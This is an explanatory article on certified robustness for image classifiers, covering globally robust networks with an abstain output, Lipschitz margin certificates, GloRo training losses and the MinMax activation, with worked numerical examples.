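# Globally robust neural networks: MinMax activations, Lipschitz-constrained layers and the accuracy cost

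## What does it mean for a neural network to be globally robust?

A globally robust neural network is a classifier that never gives different class labels to two inputs within a set distance of each other. It abstains where it cannot guarantee this. The property is meant to address a weakness researchers found in the early 2010s, that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can switch a network's prediction. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defined the property in the form this line of work uses. The main way to achieve it is to limit how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes, but networks with this limit classify fewer images correctly than networks without it.

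### Logits and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. For a small colour photograph and ten classes, the network turns 3,072 numbers into ten logits. Ordinary training adjusts the network to give the correct class the largest logit, but it does not limit how much the logits can change when the picture changes slightly.

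An adversarial example exploits this. It is an input altered very slightly, in a direction chosen to make the network err. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the field by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the discovery to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by solving a minimisation problem over the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They also offered a first explanation, which was that a network applies a sequence of operations, each of which can amplify a disturbance. Their bounds on the total amplification were very large.

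Many defences followed. The best known is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. But an attack only approximates the worst possible perturbation, so a network that withstands every attack its designers tried may still fail against a better one. Brau and colleagues recount that this happened to one empirical defence after another. If a proof shows that no perturbation below a given size can change the prediction for an input, even a better attack cannot succeed on that input without a perturbation of at least that size.

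### How small a perturbation is

Any such proof needs a measure of the perturbation's size. Most of the work on Lipschitz-based certification uses the ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance extended to many dimensions. For two images, it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding colour values. The largest distance the proof must cover is written ε, so the perturbed versions of an image x that matter fill a ball of radius ε around x.

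On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the usual radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each colour value in a stored image takes one of 256 levels, so an attacker can reach this radius by changing a single value by 36 levels. Spreading the change evenly over all 3,072 values of an image would shift each one by 36/√3072, or about 0.65 of a level. Since stored images hold only whole levels, a more realistic attack shifts 1,296 values by exactly one level and leaves the rest alone, which covers the same distance. Nobody would see the difference. The accuracy figures for networks that resist this threat make sense only given how modest it is.

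### From local to global robustness

A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The definition concerns one input at a time. A user of a deployed network cares about inputs that have not arrived yet, so the natural wish is for local robustness at every input at once.

No useful classifier can be locally robust at every input with a fixed radius ε, however small. If one were, we could fade a picture it labels "cat" into one it labels "ship" in steps shorter than ε. Each step would have to keep the previous label, so the classifier would label the final picture "cat", which contradicts its original label of "ship". Only a classifier that gives every input the same label avoids this contradiction. Every other classifier has a decision boundary, where the label changes,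 and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together.

The robustness requirement could be limited to real photographs, since the halfway images are arguably meaningless blends. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, consider this restriction and note that it would require a formal description of which inputs are meaningful, which in general does not exist.

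Leino and colleagues instead add an extra output, ⊥, which means that the model cannot certify its prediction at this input. A model is then ε-globally robust if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, either F(x₁) = F(x₂) or at least one of the two outputs is ⊥. The fade from cat to ship is now compatible with robustness, because the model abstains across a gap at least ε wide between the two labels. An attacker who can move an input by at most ε can still make the model abstain, but cannot turn one label into another.

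A model that always abstains satisfies the definition, so global robustness is useful only if the model is also accurate. Training should therefore place the gaps where few real images lie.

Suppose a routine returns the label from any ordinary classifier only when the classifier is provably locally robust at that input with radius ε/2, and returns ⊥ otherwise. Leino and colleagues prove that the resulting model is globally robust at radius ε. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart and both receive labels, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of each. Local robustness means the midpoint has the same label as x₁ and the same label as x₂, so the two labels agree. For example, a model that abstains unless it can certify a radius of 36/255 is globally robust at 72/255. Accuracy tables nevertheless use the smaller radius, the one certified at each input, and ε has that meaning wherever accuracy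 figures appear below.

### The margin certificate

The wrapper needs a fast way to prove local robustness, but deciding exactly whether a prediction is robust is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Known exact methods can take impractically long as the network grows. With a bound on the network's rate of change, the wrapper can prove robustness without solving this problem exactly.

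The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number K for which

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope between any two points of its graph. On the number line, the sine function has constant 1, while x² has none because it gets steeper without limit. Brau and colleagues point out that feed-forward networks made of standard layers have a finite constant (the attention layers of transformers are the exception), but after ordinary training nobody knows its value, and estimates that take little compute tend to be far too high.

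Suppose, though, that the constant is known. Write a for the logit of the predicted class and b for the logit of some rival, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of the difference a − b. When the input moves by a distance d, the difference shrinks by at most Kd. As long as Kd is smaller than the difference at the starting point, a stays ahead of b and the rival cannot take over. The same holds for every other rival. If one K covers them all, the runner-up is the most dangerous, and the gap between the largest logit and the runner-up is the margin. This yields the certificate, a radius within which the prediction cannot change:

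certified radius = margin / K.

Strictly, the guarantee covers every distance below this radius, since at the radius itself the two logits could tie.

For a 1-Lipschitz network, whose logit vector never moves further than its input, K is at most √2 under the ℓ2 distance. If the input moves by d, the logit vector moves by at most d. The difference between the winning logit and its rival shrinks most when the winner falls and the rival rises by the same amount s. This move has length √(s² + s²) = s√2, so s is at most d/√2, and the difference shrinks by 2s, which is at most √2·d. The certified radius is therefore the margin divided by √2, or by L√2 if the network's Lipschitz constant is L instead of 1.

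In a cruder argument, each logit can move by the full d independently, so the difference can drop by up to 2d. Leino and colleagues first present their construction this way, then give the tighter version, which bounds the difference directly. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the tighter version certifies a radius about 41% larger from the same logits. With this version, such a network needs a margin above about 0.20 to certify a radius of 36/255.

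The size of a margin doesn't measure robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is also known. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with two networks and one CIFAR-10 image. A conventional 56-layer network (a ResNet-56) has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, half the usual radius. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 at the same image, although its margin there, by the formula above, is only about 0.34. One image is little evidence about averages, but it shows that a network can have a much larger margin and still be less robust.

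Computing the certificate takes a single run of the network, because that run produces the logits and K is the same for every input. The certificate is also deterministic, unlike the guarantee from randomized smoothing, a rival method that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input and certifies only with high probability. The certified radius may be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, because K describes the steepest place anywhere in the input space. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so a network that labels a cat "ship" with a large margin is certified to label nearby images "ship" as well.

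### Three ways to count correct answers

Papers in this field report up to three accuracies for the same network, and arguments about how much accuracy is lost by making a network globally robust rely mostly on the differences between them.

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered test images that the underlying classifier gets right, with abstention ignored.
- **Attack accuracy** is the share it still gets right while a particular attack alters each image within radius ε. The usual attack is PGD (projected gradient descent), which nudges the image again and again in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball.
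- **Certified accuracy** is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which it also has a certificate of radius ε. Papers call it verified-robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA).

Ideally, we would measure the share of images on which the classifier is both right and truly robust, but usually nobody can compute it. Attack accuracy is an upper limit on this share, since a stronger attack might succeed where PGD failed. Certified accuracy is a lower limit, since a robust prediction may lack a certificate. The gap between these limits can be large. Leino and colleagues measured a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network at 85.7% clean accuracy, 31.9% under PGD and 0.0% certified at 36/255. Certified accuracy is zero because the bound on this network's Lipschitz constant is so large that no margin suffices, not because an attacker can break every prediction.

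Certified accuracy is also the ordinary accuracy of the globally robust model. No test image has ⊥ as its true label, so an abstention never counts as correct. The model is therefore correct exactly when the underlying classifier is right and the certificate reaches ε, which is the definition of certified accuracy. The clean accuracy reported beside it is the underlying classifier's accuracy without abstentions, which is not the accuracy a user gets with the guarantee.

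Suppose the underlying classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly and the model can certify 60 of those. Clean accuracy is then 80% and certified accuracy is 60%. Of the other 40 images, the classifier labels 20 correctly, but the model abstains because it can't certify them. The classifier gets the remaining 20 wrong, and the model abstains on some of these and returns a certified wrong label on the others. Neither percentage shows how those last 20 divide, which matters to anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

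### The benchmarks

Five image collections account for most of the published results.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Values per image |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, 10 classes | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels, 10 classes | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 colour photographs of the same size, 100 classes | 3,072 |
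| Tiny-ImageNet | about 100,000 colour training photographs, 64×64 pixels, 200 classes | 12,288 |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million colour training photographs, commonly cropped to 224×224 pixels, 1,000 classes | 150,528 |

The meaning of the radius varies across the table. Leino and colleagues certify at 0.3 and 1.58 on MNIST and at 36/255 on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They say they use these values because earlier papers commonly did, and they do not derive them from what an attacker could do or what a person could see. A radius of 1.58 on MNIST allows every pixel to change by about 14 grey levels, or two pixels to turn from black to white. On Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 spread evenly is about a third of one level per value, half of what it is on CIFAR-10, because the image has four times as many values. A higher certified accuracy on one benchmark than on another is therefore not evidence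 that the network is more robust.

### Other definitions, and checking a finished network

"Global robustness" also has other meanings, mostly among researchers who verify networks after training. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave out the abstain class and require only that inputs with a margin of at least δ keep their label. Their verifier searches for the smallest such δ, but after three hours its upper and lower bounds still differ by 1.9 on average. Under the ℓ2 distance, a 1-Lipschitz network meets a requirement of this kind for any δ above √2·ε, with no search. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, instead set the threshold on the network's confidence, the probability computed from its logits. One version of their property applies when confidence is high at one of the two inputs, and a weaker version applies only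 when it is high at both. They acknowledge that such a guarantee can be empty if no input ever reaches the threshold. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, require that the output change by no more than δ whenever the input changes by no more than ε. All these checks scale poorly because the verifier must cover every pair of nearby inputs, not just the neighborhood of one input. The June 2026 verifier of Athavale and colleagues raised the limit from 15 ReLU units to 500, but several of its runs hit the two-hour time limit and none of its four test problems involved images. In August 2026, Fukuda and colleagues handled image networks of up to 9,518 neurons by confining the inputs to a small box around a chosen image, so the guarantee covers only a small part of the input space. Even so, their method and the faster approximate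 verifier it builds on together settled only 319 of 817 problems, and only 33 of the 158 on CIFAR-10. A network built with a known Lipschitz bound doesn't need this verification, provided that training can make its margins large enough for the bound to be useful.

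## How does a GloRo Net build its guarantee into training?

The margin certificate is useful only when the Lipschitz bound is small compared with the margins, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it small. Leino and colleagues computed a bound of about 12 million for a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, which would need a margin of about 1.7 million to certify a radius of 36/255. Their GloRo Net (short for globally robust network) builds the certificate into an ordinary classifier by adding one output, which scores highest whenever the certificate fails. Failing to certify an image then counts as a misclassification, so standard training reduces these failures like any other error.

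### The abstain logit

Take a classifier with logits f₁(x), …, fₘ(x), and let j be the class it predicts at x. Suppose Kᵢ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of logit i alone. If the input moves by at most ε, logit i can rise by at most Kᵢε and the winning logit can fall by at most Kⱼε. In the worst case both happen at once, and the gap between them shrinks by (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε. The abstain logit adds this whole amount to each rival and takes the largest result:

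f⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of [ fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε ].

The GloRo Net has m + 1 outputs, the m original logits and f⊥, and it returns whichever is largest. If f⊥ ties with the largest original logit, the network abstains.

As with the certificate, bounding the difference between two logits directly is tighter than bounding each one alone. Let Kᵢⱼ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference fⱼ − fᵢ, which we can call the margin constant for the pair. Then

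f⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of [ fᵢ(x) + Kᵢⱼε ].

Suppose a network with three classes gives logits of 3.0, 1.2 and 0.5, and the margin constant between the first class and each rival is 2. At ε = 0.5, the abstain logit is 1.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2, which is below 3.0, so the network returns the first class. At ε = 1, the abstain logit is 1.2 + 2 × 1 = 3.2, which is above 3.0, so the network abstains. The abstain logit equals 3.0 when ε = 0.9. This is the certified radius, the margin of 1.8 divided by the margin constant of 2.

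The formula raises every rival's logit before taking the maximum because, when the margin constants differ, the runner-up may not have the highest raised logit. If the constant for the third class were 4, its raised logit at ε = 0.5 would be 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, higher than the runner-up's 2.2. The certified radius would be 2.5/4, or 0.625, even though the third class has the smallest logit.

### Why a returned label is robust

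In Theorem 1, Leino and colleagues state that if a GloRo Net returns a label at x, the label is the underlying classifier's prediction, and the classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε.

The first half follows from the definition. For predicted class j, f⊥ is the largest of the other classes' logits after a non-negative amount is added to each, so none of those logits can exceed f⊥. Any label other than ⊥ that the GloRo Net returns must therefore be j, with fⱼ(x) > f⊥(x).

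For the second half, take any x′ within ε of x and any rival i. With the per-class constants,

fᵢ(x′) ≤ fᵢ(x) + Kᵢε ≤ f⊥(x) − Kⱼε < fⱼ(x) − Kⱼε ≤ fⱼ(x′).

The first and last steps use the Lipschitz bounds on the two logits. The second rearranges the definition of f⊥, and the third uses fⱼ(x) > f⊥(x). Class j therefore still has a higher logit than class i at x′. This holds for every other class i, so the prediction has not changed.

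The proof is shorter with margin constants. At x, the difference fⱼ − fᵢ is greater than Kᵢⱼε because fⱼ(x) > f⊥(x) ≥ fᵢ(x) + Kᵢⱼε. The difference can fall by at most Kᵢⱼε between x and x′, so it is still positive at x′.

Neither proof depends on where the constants come from. Any valid upper bounds will do, and smaller ones certify more inputs.

### From one input to every pair

A GloRo Net built with ε/2 is globally robust at ε (Theorem 2). The proof uses the same midpoint argument as for the abstaining wrapper, with local robustness at radius ε/2 following from Theorem 1. The GloRo Net may abstain at the midpoint between two inputs that it labels, but the proof still holds because it uses only the underlying classifier's label there, and that classifier never abstains.

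In the example, a network set to ε = 0.5 is globally robust at 1.0, so any input it assigns to another class is more than 1.0 away from this input.

### A Lipschitz bound from the layers

The construction still needs values for the Lipschitz constants. A feed-forward network applies its layers in sequence, and each layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most its Lipschitz constant. If the first layer can at most double a distance and the second can at most triple it, together they can increase it at most sixfold. The product of the layers' constants is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

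Dense layers and convolutions are linear apart from an added bias, which shifts any two outputs equally and so doesn't change the distance between them. Under the ℓ2 distance, the Lipschitz constant of such a layer is its spectral norm. ReLU has constant 1, since replacing negative values with zero never moves two numbers further apart. MinMax, the activation in the best GloRo Nets, also has constant 1. The activations therefore don't change the product of the Lipschitz constants, which is just the product of the linear layers' spectral norms.

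The last layer needs separate treatment to give margin constants. It computes logit i as the dot product of a row of weights wᵢ with the output of the previous layer, plus a bias. The difference fⱼ − fᵢ is then the dot product of wⱼ − wᵢ with that same output, plus a constant, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it changes at most ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ times as fast. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, write the resulting constant as

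Kᵢⱼ = ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ × (product of the spectral norms of all earlier layers).

The margin constant of 2 in the example could come from two earlier layers with spectral norms 1.6 and 1.25, whose product is 2, and last-layer rows of (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.5), whose difference (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. For the same network and logits, bounding the two logits separately would give Kᵢ + Kⱼ ≈ 2.79 and reduce the certified radius from 0.9 to about 0.65.

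Other architectures need extra rules. A residual block, which adds its input x to the output g(x) of a small sub-network, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 plus that of g. Hu and colleagues point out that this bound is usually loose, because it is exact only if x and g(x) change in the same direction.

The product itself can be a very loose bound. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 10, so the bound is 100, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

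Training against the bound reduces this looseness as well as the bound itself. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) tested an earlier method that also trains with a global bound. They compared the bound with the steepest slope they could find by search. The bound was about 40 times that slope in an ordinary network and 1.42 times after their training. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues' GloRo Net had a bound of 15.8, and a search found slopes as steep as 11.0. A search can miss the steepest slope, so if anything these figures overstate the looseness.

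### Estimating each spectral norm

Computing every spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so GloRo Nets estimate them by power iteration. The routine starts with a random vector u of length 1, multiplies it by the layer's matrix W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the part along the largest singular value soon dominates and the length of Wu approaches the spectral norm.

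Suppose a matrix has singular values 2 and 1, and the starting vector has equal parts along both directions. The first estimate of the largest singular value is 1.58. It rises to 1.96 after one round and 1.997 after two. Convergence takes longer when the two largest singular values are closer together.

For a convolution, W would be an enormous matrix, but the routine doesn't need to construct it. Tsuzuku and colleagues apply the convolution as usual and use automatic differentiation to multiply by Wᵀ, since the gradient of ½‖Wu‖² with respect to u is WᵀWu.

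Training needs only a few rounds per step because the weights change little between steps, so the routine can start from the previous step's vector, which is still nearly right. Tsuzuku and colleagues run one round per step, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. Leino and colleagues tried between one and ten rounds and settled on five for their MinMax networks. After each epoch (a full pass through the training images), they ran the iteration until the estimate converged to a tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

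An unfinished estimate is always too low, since a matrix cannot stretch a unit vector by more than its spectral norm. During training, this only makes the abstain logit slightly too small, which weakens the training signal a little. In a finished network, it would make the certified radius too large, so the iteration has to converge before anyone relies on the certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, object that even after convergence, power iteration does not strictly guarantee an upper bound, and they replace it with a slower method that does.

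### Why certification costs one run of the network

The margin constants stay fixed after training because the weights do. A ten-class network has 45 pairs of classes and therefore 45 constants, which can be computed once and stored. To certify a new image, the program runs the network, adds ε times the stored constant to each rival's logit, and compares the largest result with the winning logit. This takes only a few additions beyond the usual run. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's public code library, *gloro*, includes a function that refines the estimates until they converge and then fixes the constants in the model, which makes prediction faster but means the model can no longer be trained.

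The same Lipschitz constants work for any radius ε, so a user can change ε on a finished network without retraining it. However, the network's margins will usually be most useful near the radius it trained for.

A local Lipschitz bound covers only the ball around one input, so it can be much smaller than the global bound and certify more inputs. But the program must recompute it for each input, and during training it takes memory for every image in the batch. Leino and colleagues argue that a network trained for the global bound can certify just as much, and they prove that in principle a suitable network always exists.

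### Training with an output that is never correct

The label of a training image is a list of zeros with a 1 at the correct class. For a GloRo Net, Leino and colleagues append one more zero, because ⊥ is never the correct answer. They then train with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The network turns its outputs into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With t for the correct class, the loss is

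loss = −log [ exp(fₜ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₘ) + exp(f⊥)) ].

If the first class is correct in the running example, an ordinary classifier would have a loss of 0.22. The GloRo Net's loss is 0.53 at ε = 0.5, where it certifies the prediction, and 0.90 at ε = 1, where it abstains. The loss falls smoothly as the abstain logit drops, with no jump when the network starts to certify the prediction. Training therefore keeps widening the margins of images that the network already certifies.

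Training can lower this loss by raising the correct logit or lowering the others, as in an ordinary network. It can also reduce the margin constants, which depend on every layer's weights and are used to compute f⊥. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such term. Once a classifier gets an image right, multiplying all its logits by ten lowers the ordinary loss further, which is one way ordinary training drives Lipschitz constants up. In a GloRo Net, the same multiplication also makes the margin constants ten times larger. In the example at ε = 1, the winning logit would then trail f⊥ by 2 instead of 0.2, and the loss would rise from 0.90 to 2.13. To turn an abstention into a certified answer, training has to increase the margin relative to the constant.

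GloRo training can lower a network's Lipschitz constant quickly. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) applied it to conventionally trained networks that reconstruct images sent over a noisy radio channel. Within five epochs, the constant fell from 41.9 to 6.5 in the smallest network and from 215.6 to 25.5 in the largest. Reconstruction quality also fell, by 0.7 to 2.1 decibels on one type of channel, with the largest drop in the largest network.

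### Weighting robustness separately

Plain cross-entropy gives the designer no direct control over how much robustness counts against accuracy. The loss above splits exactly into two parts:

loss = −log pₜ − log(1 − q⊥),

where pₜ is the probability that the underlying classifier gives to the correct class, and q⊥ is the probability that the GloRo Net gives to abstaining. At ε = 0.5 in the example, the 0.53 consists of 0.22 for classification and 0.31 for abstention. The two parts have equal weight.

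Leino and colleagues found that they could certify more images with a second loss that weights the parts separately. They adapted it from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Zhang and colleagues observe that an attacker can succeed on an image either because the classifier is already wrong about it or because the classifier is right but has a decision boundary within ε. Their loss has one term for each case. The first is an ordinary classification loss, and the second measures how much an attack on the image can change the output. In the version for many classes, as *SORA* (2026) describes it, the second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and the attack is usually ten steps of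 PGD.

The GloRo version replaces the attacked output with the output that includes the abstain logit:

L(x, t) = CE(f(x), t) + λ · KL( f̄(x) ‖ f(x) ),

where CE is cross-entropy, f is the underlying classifier, f̄ is the GloRo Net and λ sets the weight on robustness. The formula needs some care in practice. The underlying classifier gives ⊥ no probability at all, and the divergence in the order written is infinite in that case, so a program must either swap the two or give ⊥ a tiny probability in f. With the order swapped, the divergence is exactly −log(1 − q⊥). Setting λ = 1 then gives back the plain cross-entropy loss, and a larger λ puts more weight on avoiding abstentions.

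The original TRADES robustness term can be too small, because an attack may miss the worst perturbation and leave an image looking robust when a better attack would break it, whereas the GloRo term can be large even for a robust image, because the abstain logit is calculated from a change at least as bad as any real one. The GloRo term also needs no attack, which saves the ten extra passes through the network that PGD would take at each training step.

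In both GloRo losses, the abstain logit measures rivals against the predicted class, even when that class is wrong. For a misclassified image, the second term therefore rewards a wider margin around the wrong class, and only the classification term counteracts this. This may be why it helps to start with a small λ and increase it gradually. Leino and colleagues did this in several experiments, for example raising λ from 0.1 to 2 over 500 epochs on MNIST, so that the network learned to classify before robustness carried much weight.

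### Lipschitz-margin training

The closest earlier method is the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues. It has no abstain class and instead adds √2·c·L to the logit of every wrong class during training, then computes the ordinary loss. Here c is the radius the designer wants to certify, and L is a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector. The loss is low only if the correct class still has the highest logit after this addition, which is the condition for certifying the image at radius c. Their experiments replaced √2·L with tighter constants computed from the last layer's rows.

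On photographs of house numbers, a 16-layer network trained this way classified 96.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 98.3% for a conventional one. Under an attack of size 0.5, it classified 55.1% correctly, compared with 21.0% for the conventional network. Its provable radii were far smaller, with a median of about 0.03. When Tsuzuku and colleagues modified the network and trained it for c = 0.1, the median rose above 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86%. They note that for an extremely large c the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless for classification. The same is true of a GloRo Net with a very large ε.

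For a correctly classified image with few classes, the two methods give similar losses. In the running example at ε = 0.5, with the same constant of 2, Lipschitz-margin training raises the rival logits to 2.2 and 1.5 and has a loss of 0.51, close to the GloRo Net's 0.53. The methods differ more when the prediction is wrong. Suppose the correct class is the second one, with logit 1.2. Lipschitz-margin training raises the wrongly predicted class's logit from 3.0 to 4.0, and the gradient pushes the correct logit up with a strength of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The GloRo Net builds its abstain logit, f⊥, from the correct class's logit, because that class is now the strongest rival of the predicted one. Raising the correct logit therefore raises f⊥ too, and the gradient pushes the correct logit up with a strength of only 0.64.

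With 200 classes, Lipschitz-margin training raises the logits of all 199 incorrect classes, including those that no small perturbation could reach. GloRo Nets don't penalise such distant classes, which Leino and colleagues consider an advantage. They report 58.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 38.1% for Lipschitz-margin training, but the figures come from separate papers with different networks, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the loss.

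Two years later, all three GloRo authors joined Hu and colleagues in arguing nearly the opposite. They wrote that because f⊥ tracks only the most threatening class, the robustness penalty widens one margin at a time, and a different class may become the most threatening at the next step. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the most threatening class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Their replacement loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), drops the single abstain logit and goes back to raising every wrong class's logit, by an amount that adapts to each margin.

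## Why do these networks use MinMax instead of ReLU?

Replacing ReLU with MinMax doesn't change the formula for the Lipschitz bound, but it does change which functions a network can compute under that bound. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) showed that a standard ReLU network cannot be both nonlinear and as steep everywhere as its bound allows. A certified classifier needs nonlinearity to separate the classes and steepness because a margin that grows slowly with distance from the decision boundary certifies only a small radius. Anil and colleagues proposed sorting the values in each layer instead of setting the negative ones to zero.

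### Sorting values in pairs

MinMax takes the values in a layer two at a time and puts the larger one first:

MinMax(x, y) = (max(x, y), min(x, y)).

Given the values 1, 3, 2 and −4, MinMax returns 3, 1, 2 and −4. ReLU would return 1, 3, 2 and 0, which loses the −4. MinMax keeps every value and is nonlinear only because the order of its outputs depends on the inputs.

Artem Chernodub and Dimitri Nowicki proposed MinMax in 2016 under the name OPLU (orthogonal permutation linear unit). Anil and colleagues generalised it to GroupSort, which splits a layer's values into groups of a fixed size and sorts each group. MinMax is GroupSort with groups of two, and FullSort sorts the whole layer as one group. MinMax and FullSort are equally expressive in principle. Enough MinMax layers can sort a whole list by swapping neighbours, and FullSort can compute MinMax if large biases first push each pair into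 its own range of values. But FullSort is often harder to train. In a small MNIST classifier with orthogonal layers, its test error was 2.06%, compared with 1.25% for MinMax.

MinMax has a Lipschitz constant of 1 because it never moves two inputs farther apart. For two inputs (a, b) and (c, d) whose entries are in the same order, MinMax swaps both pairs or neither, so the distance between them stays the same. If a > b but c < d, it swaps only the second pair, and the squared distance falls by 2(a − b)(d − c). For example, the points (3, 1) and (1, 3) start √8 apart and both end up at (3, 1).

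### How ReLU shortens the gradient

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the slope in that direction. Backpropagation computes it one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, each step keeps or reduces the gradient's length. A layer that never reduces it is called gradient norm preserving.

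MinMax preserves the gradient's length during backpropagation. Near any input without ties, it applies one fixed reordering, so it only reorders the gradient's entries. ReLU can shorten the gradient because it sets an entry to zero wherever the unit's input was negative. For example, the gradient (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. If the second unit's input was negative, ReLU returns (0.6, 0), which has length 0.6. MinMax returns either (0.6, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.6), both of which have length 1.

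These reductions in gradient length multiply from layer to layer. Suppose half the units in each layer are off and the gradient's entries are all the same size. Each ReLU layer then multiplies the gradient's length by 1/√2, so six layers reduce it to one eighth. If the margin's Lipschitz bound is still 1, an image at distance d from the decision boundary has a margin of about d/8, so its certified radius is also about d/8.

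Training could avoid the loss by keeping units on, but a ReLU that is always on just passes its input through. Anil and colleagues proved a more general result for networks with a single output, weight matrices with spectral norm at most 1, and an activation that acts on each value separately, never decreases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

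The proof starts at the last layer. Write w for its weights and dᵢ for the slope of the activation at unit i, which lies between 0 and 1. The earlier layers cannot lengthen the gradient, so it can have length 1 only if the vector with entries dᵢwᵢ also has length 1. But w itself has length at most 1, so the two lengths must be equal, which means

Σ (1 − dᵢ²) wᵢ² = 0.

No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each unit therefore either has slope 1 or has no effect on the output. The units that affect the output are linear, so the last two linear layers merge into one. Repeating the argument merges the remaining layers one by one into a single linear function.

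The theorem does not apply to MinMax because MinMax acts on pairs of values. It also does not apply to the absolute value function, which acts on single values but decreases on one side. The slope there is −1, which makes 1 − dᵢ² equal to zero, just as a slope of 1 does.

The theorem covers only the extreme case of slope 1 almost everywhere, which a classifier doesn't need, so Anil and colleagues also checked whether the conflict appears in ordinary classification. They trained MNIST classifiers with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 10 and measured how strongly each network stretched small changes to the training images in different directions. The stretching factors were between 9 and 10 with GroupSort and between about 4 and 8 with ReLU. Tighter bounds also left more ReLU units on for most images. In the worst case, about 10% of units were on for every image, so they contributed no nonlinearity.

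### The absolute value function

The function |x| is the simplest case of the conflict, because it has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero and is not linear. A ReLU network can compute it exactly as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer multiplies x by the weights (1, −1), and the second adds the two results with the weights (1, 1). Each weight vector has length √2, so the layer-by-layer bound is √2 × √2 = 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1. A network that used this bound to compute its margin could certify only half the true distance to the decision boundary.

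Scaling the weights down until the bound is 1 turns the function into |x|/2. This is the steepest symmetric V that one hidden layer can produce under that bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the steepness at the far left and the steepness at the far right add up to at most 1, so each side of a symmetric V has a steepness of at most ½.

MinMax does not have this problem. Suppose the first layer has weights (1, −1)/√2. It turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), and MinMax puts the larger value first, giving (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). A second layer with the same weights returns |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant of |x|. For x = −3, the pair is (−2.12, 2.12), MinMax swaps the two values, and the output is 3.

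MinMax can also reproduce ReLU. If one value in a pair is always zero, the larger of the two is ReLU of the other. Adding rows of zeros to the weight matrix supplies these zero values without changing the matrix's spectral norm. A MinMax network can therefore compute anything a ReLU network can under the same Lipschitz bound, although it may need twice the width.

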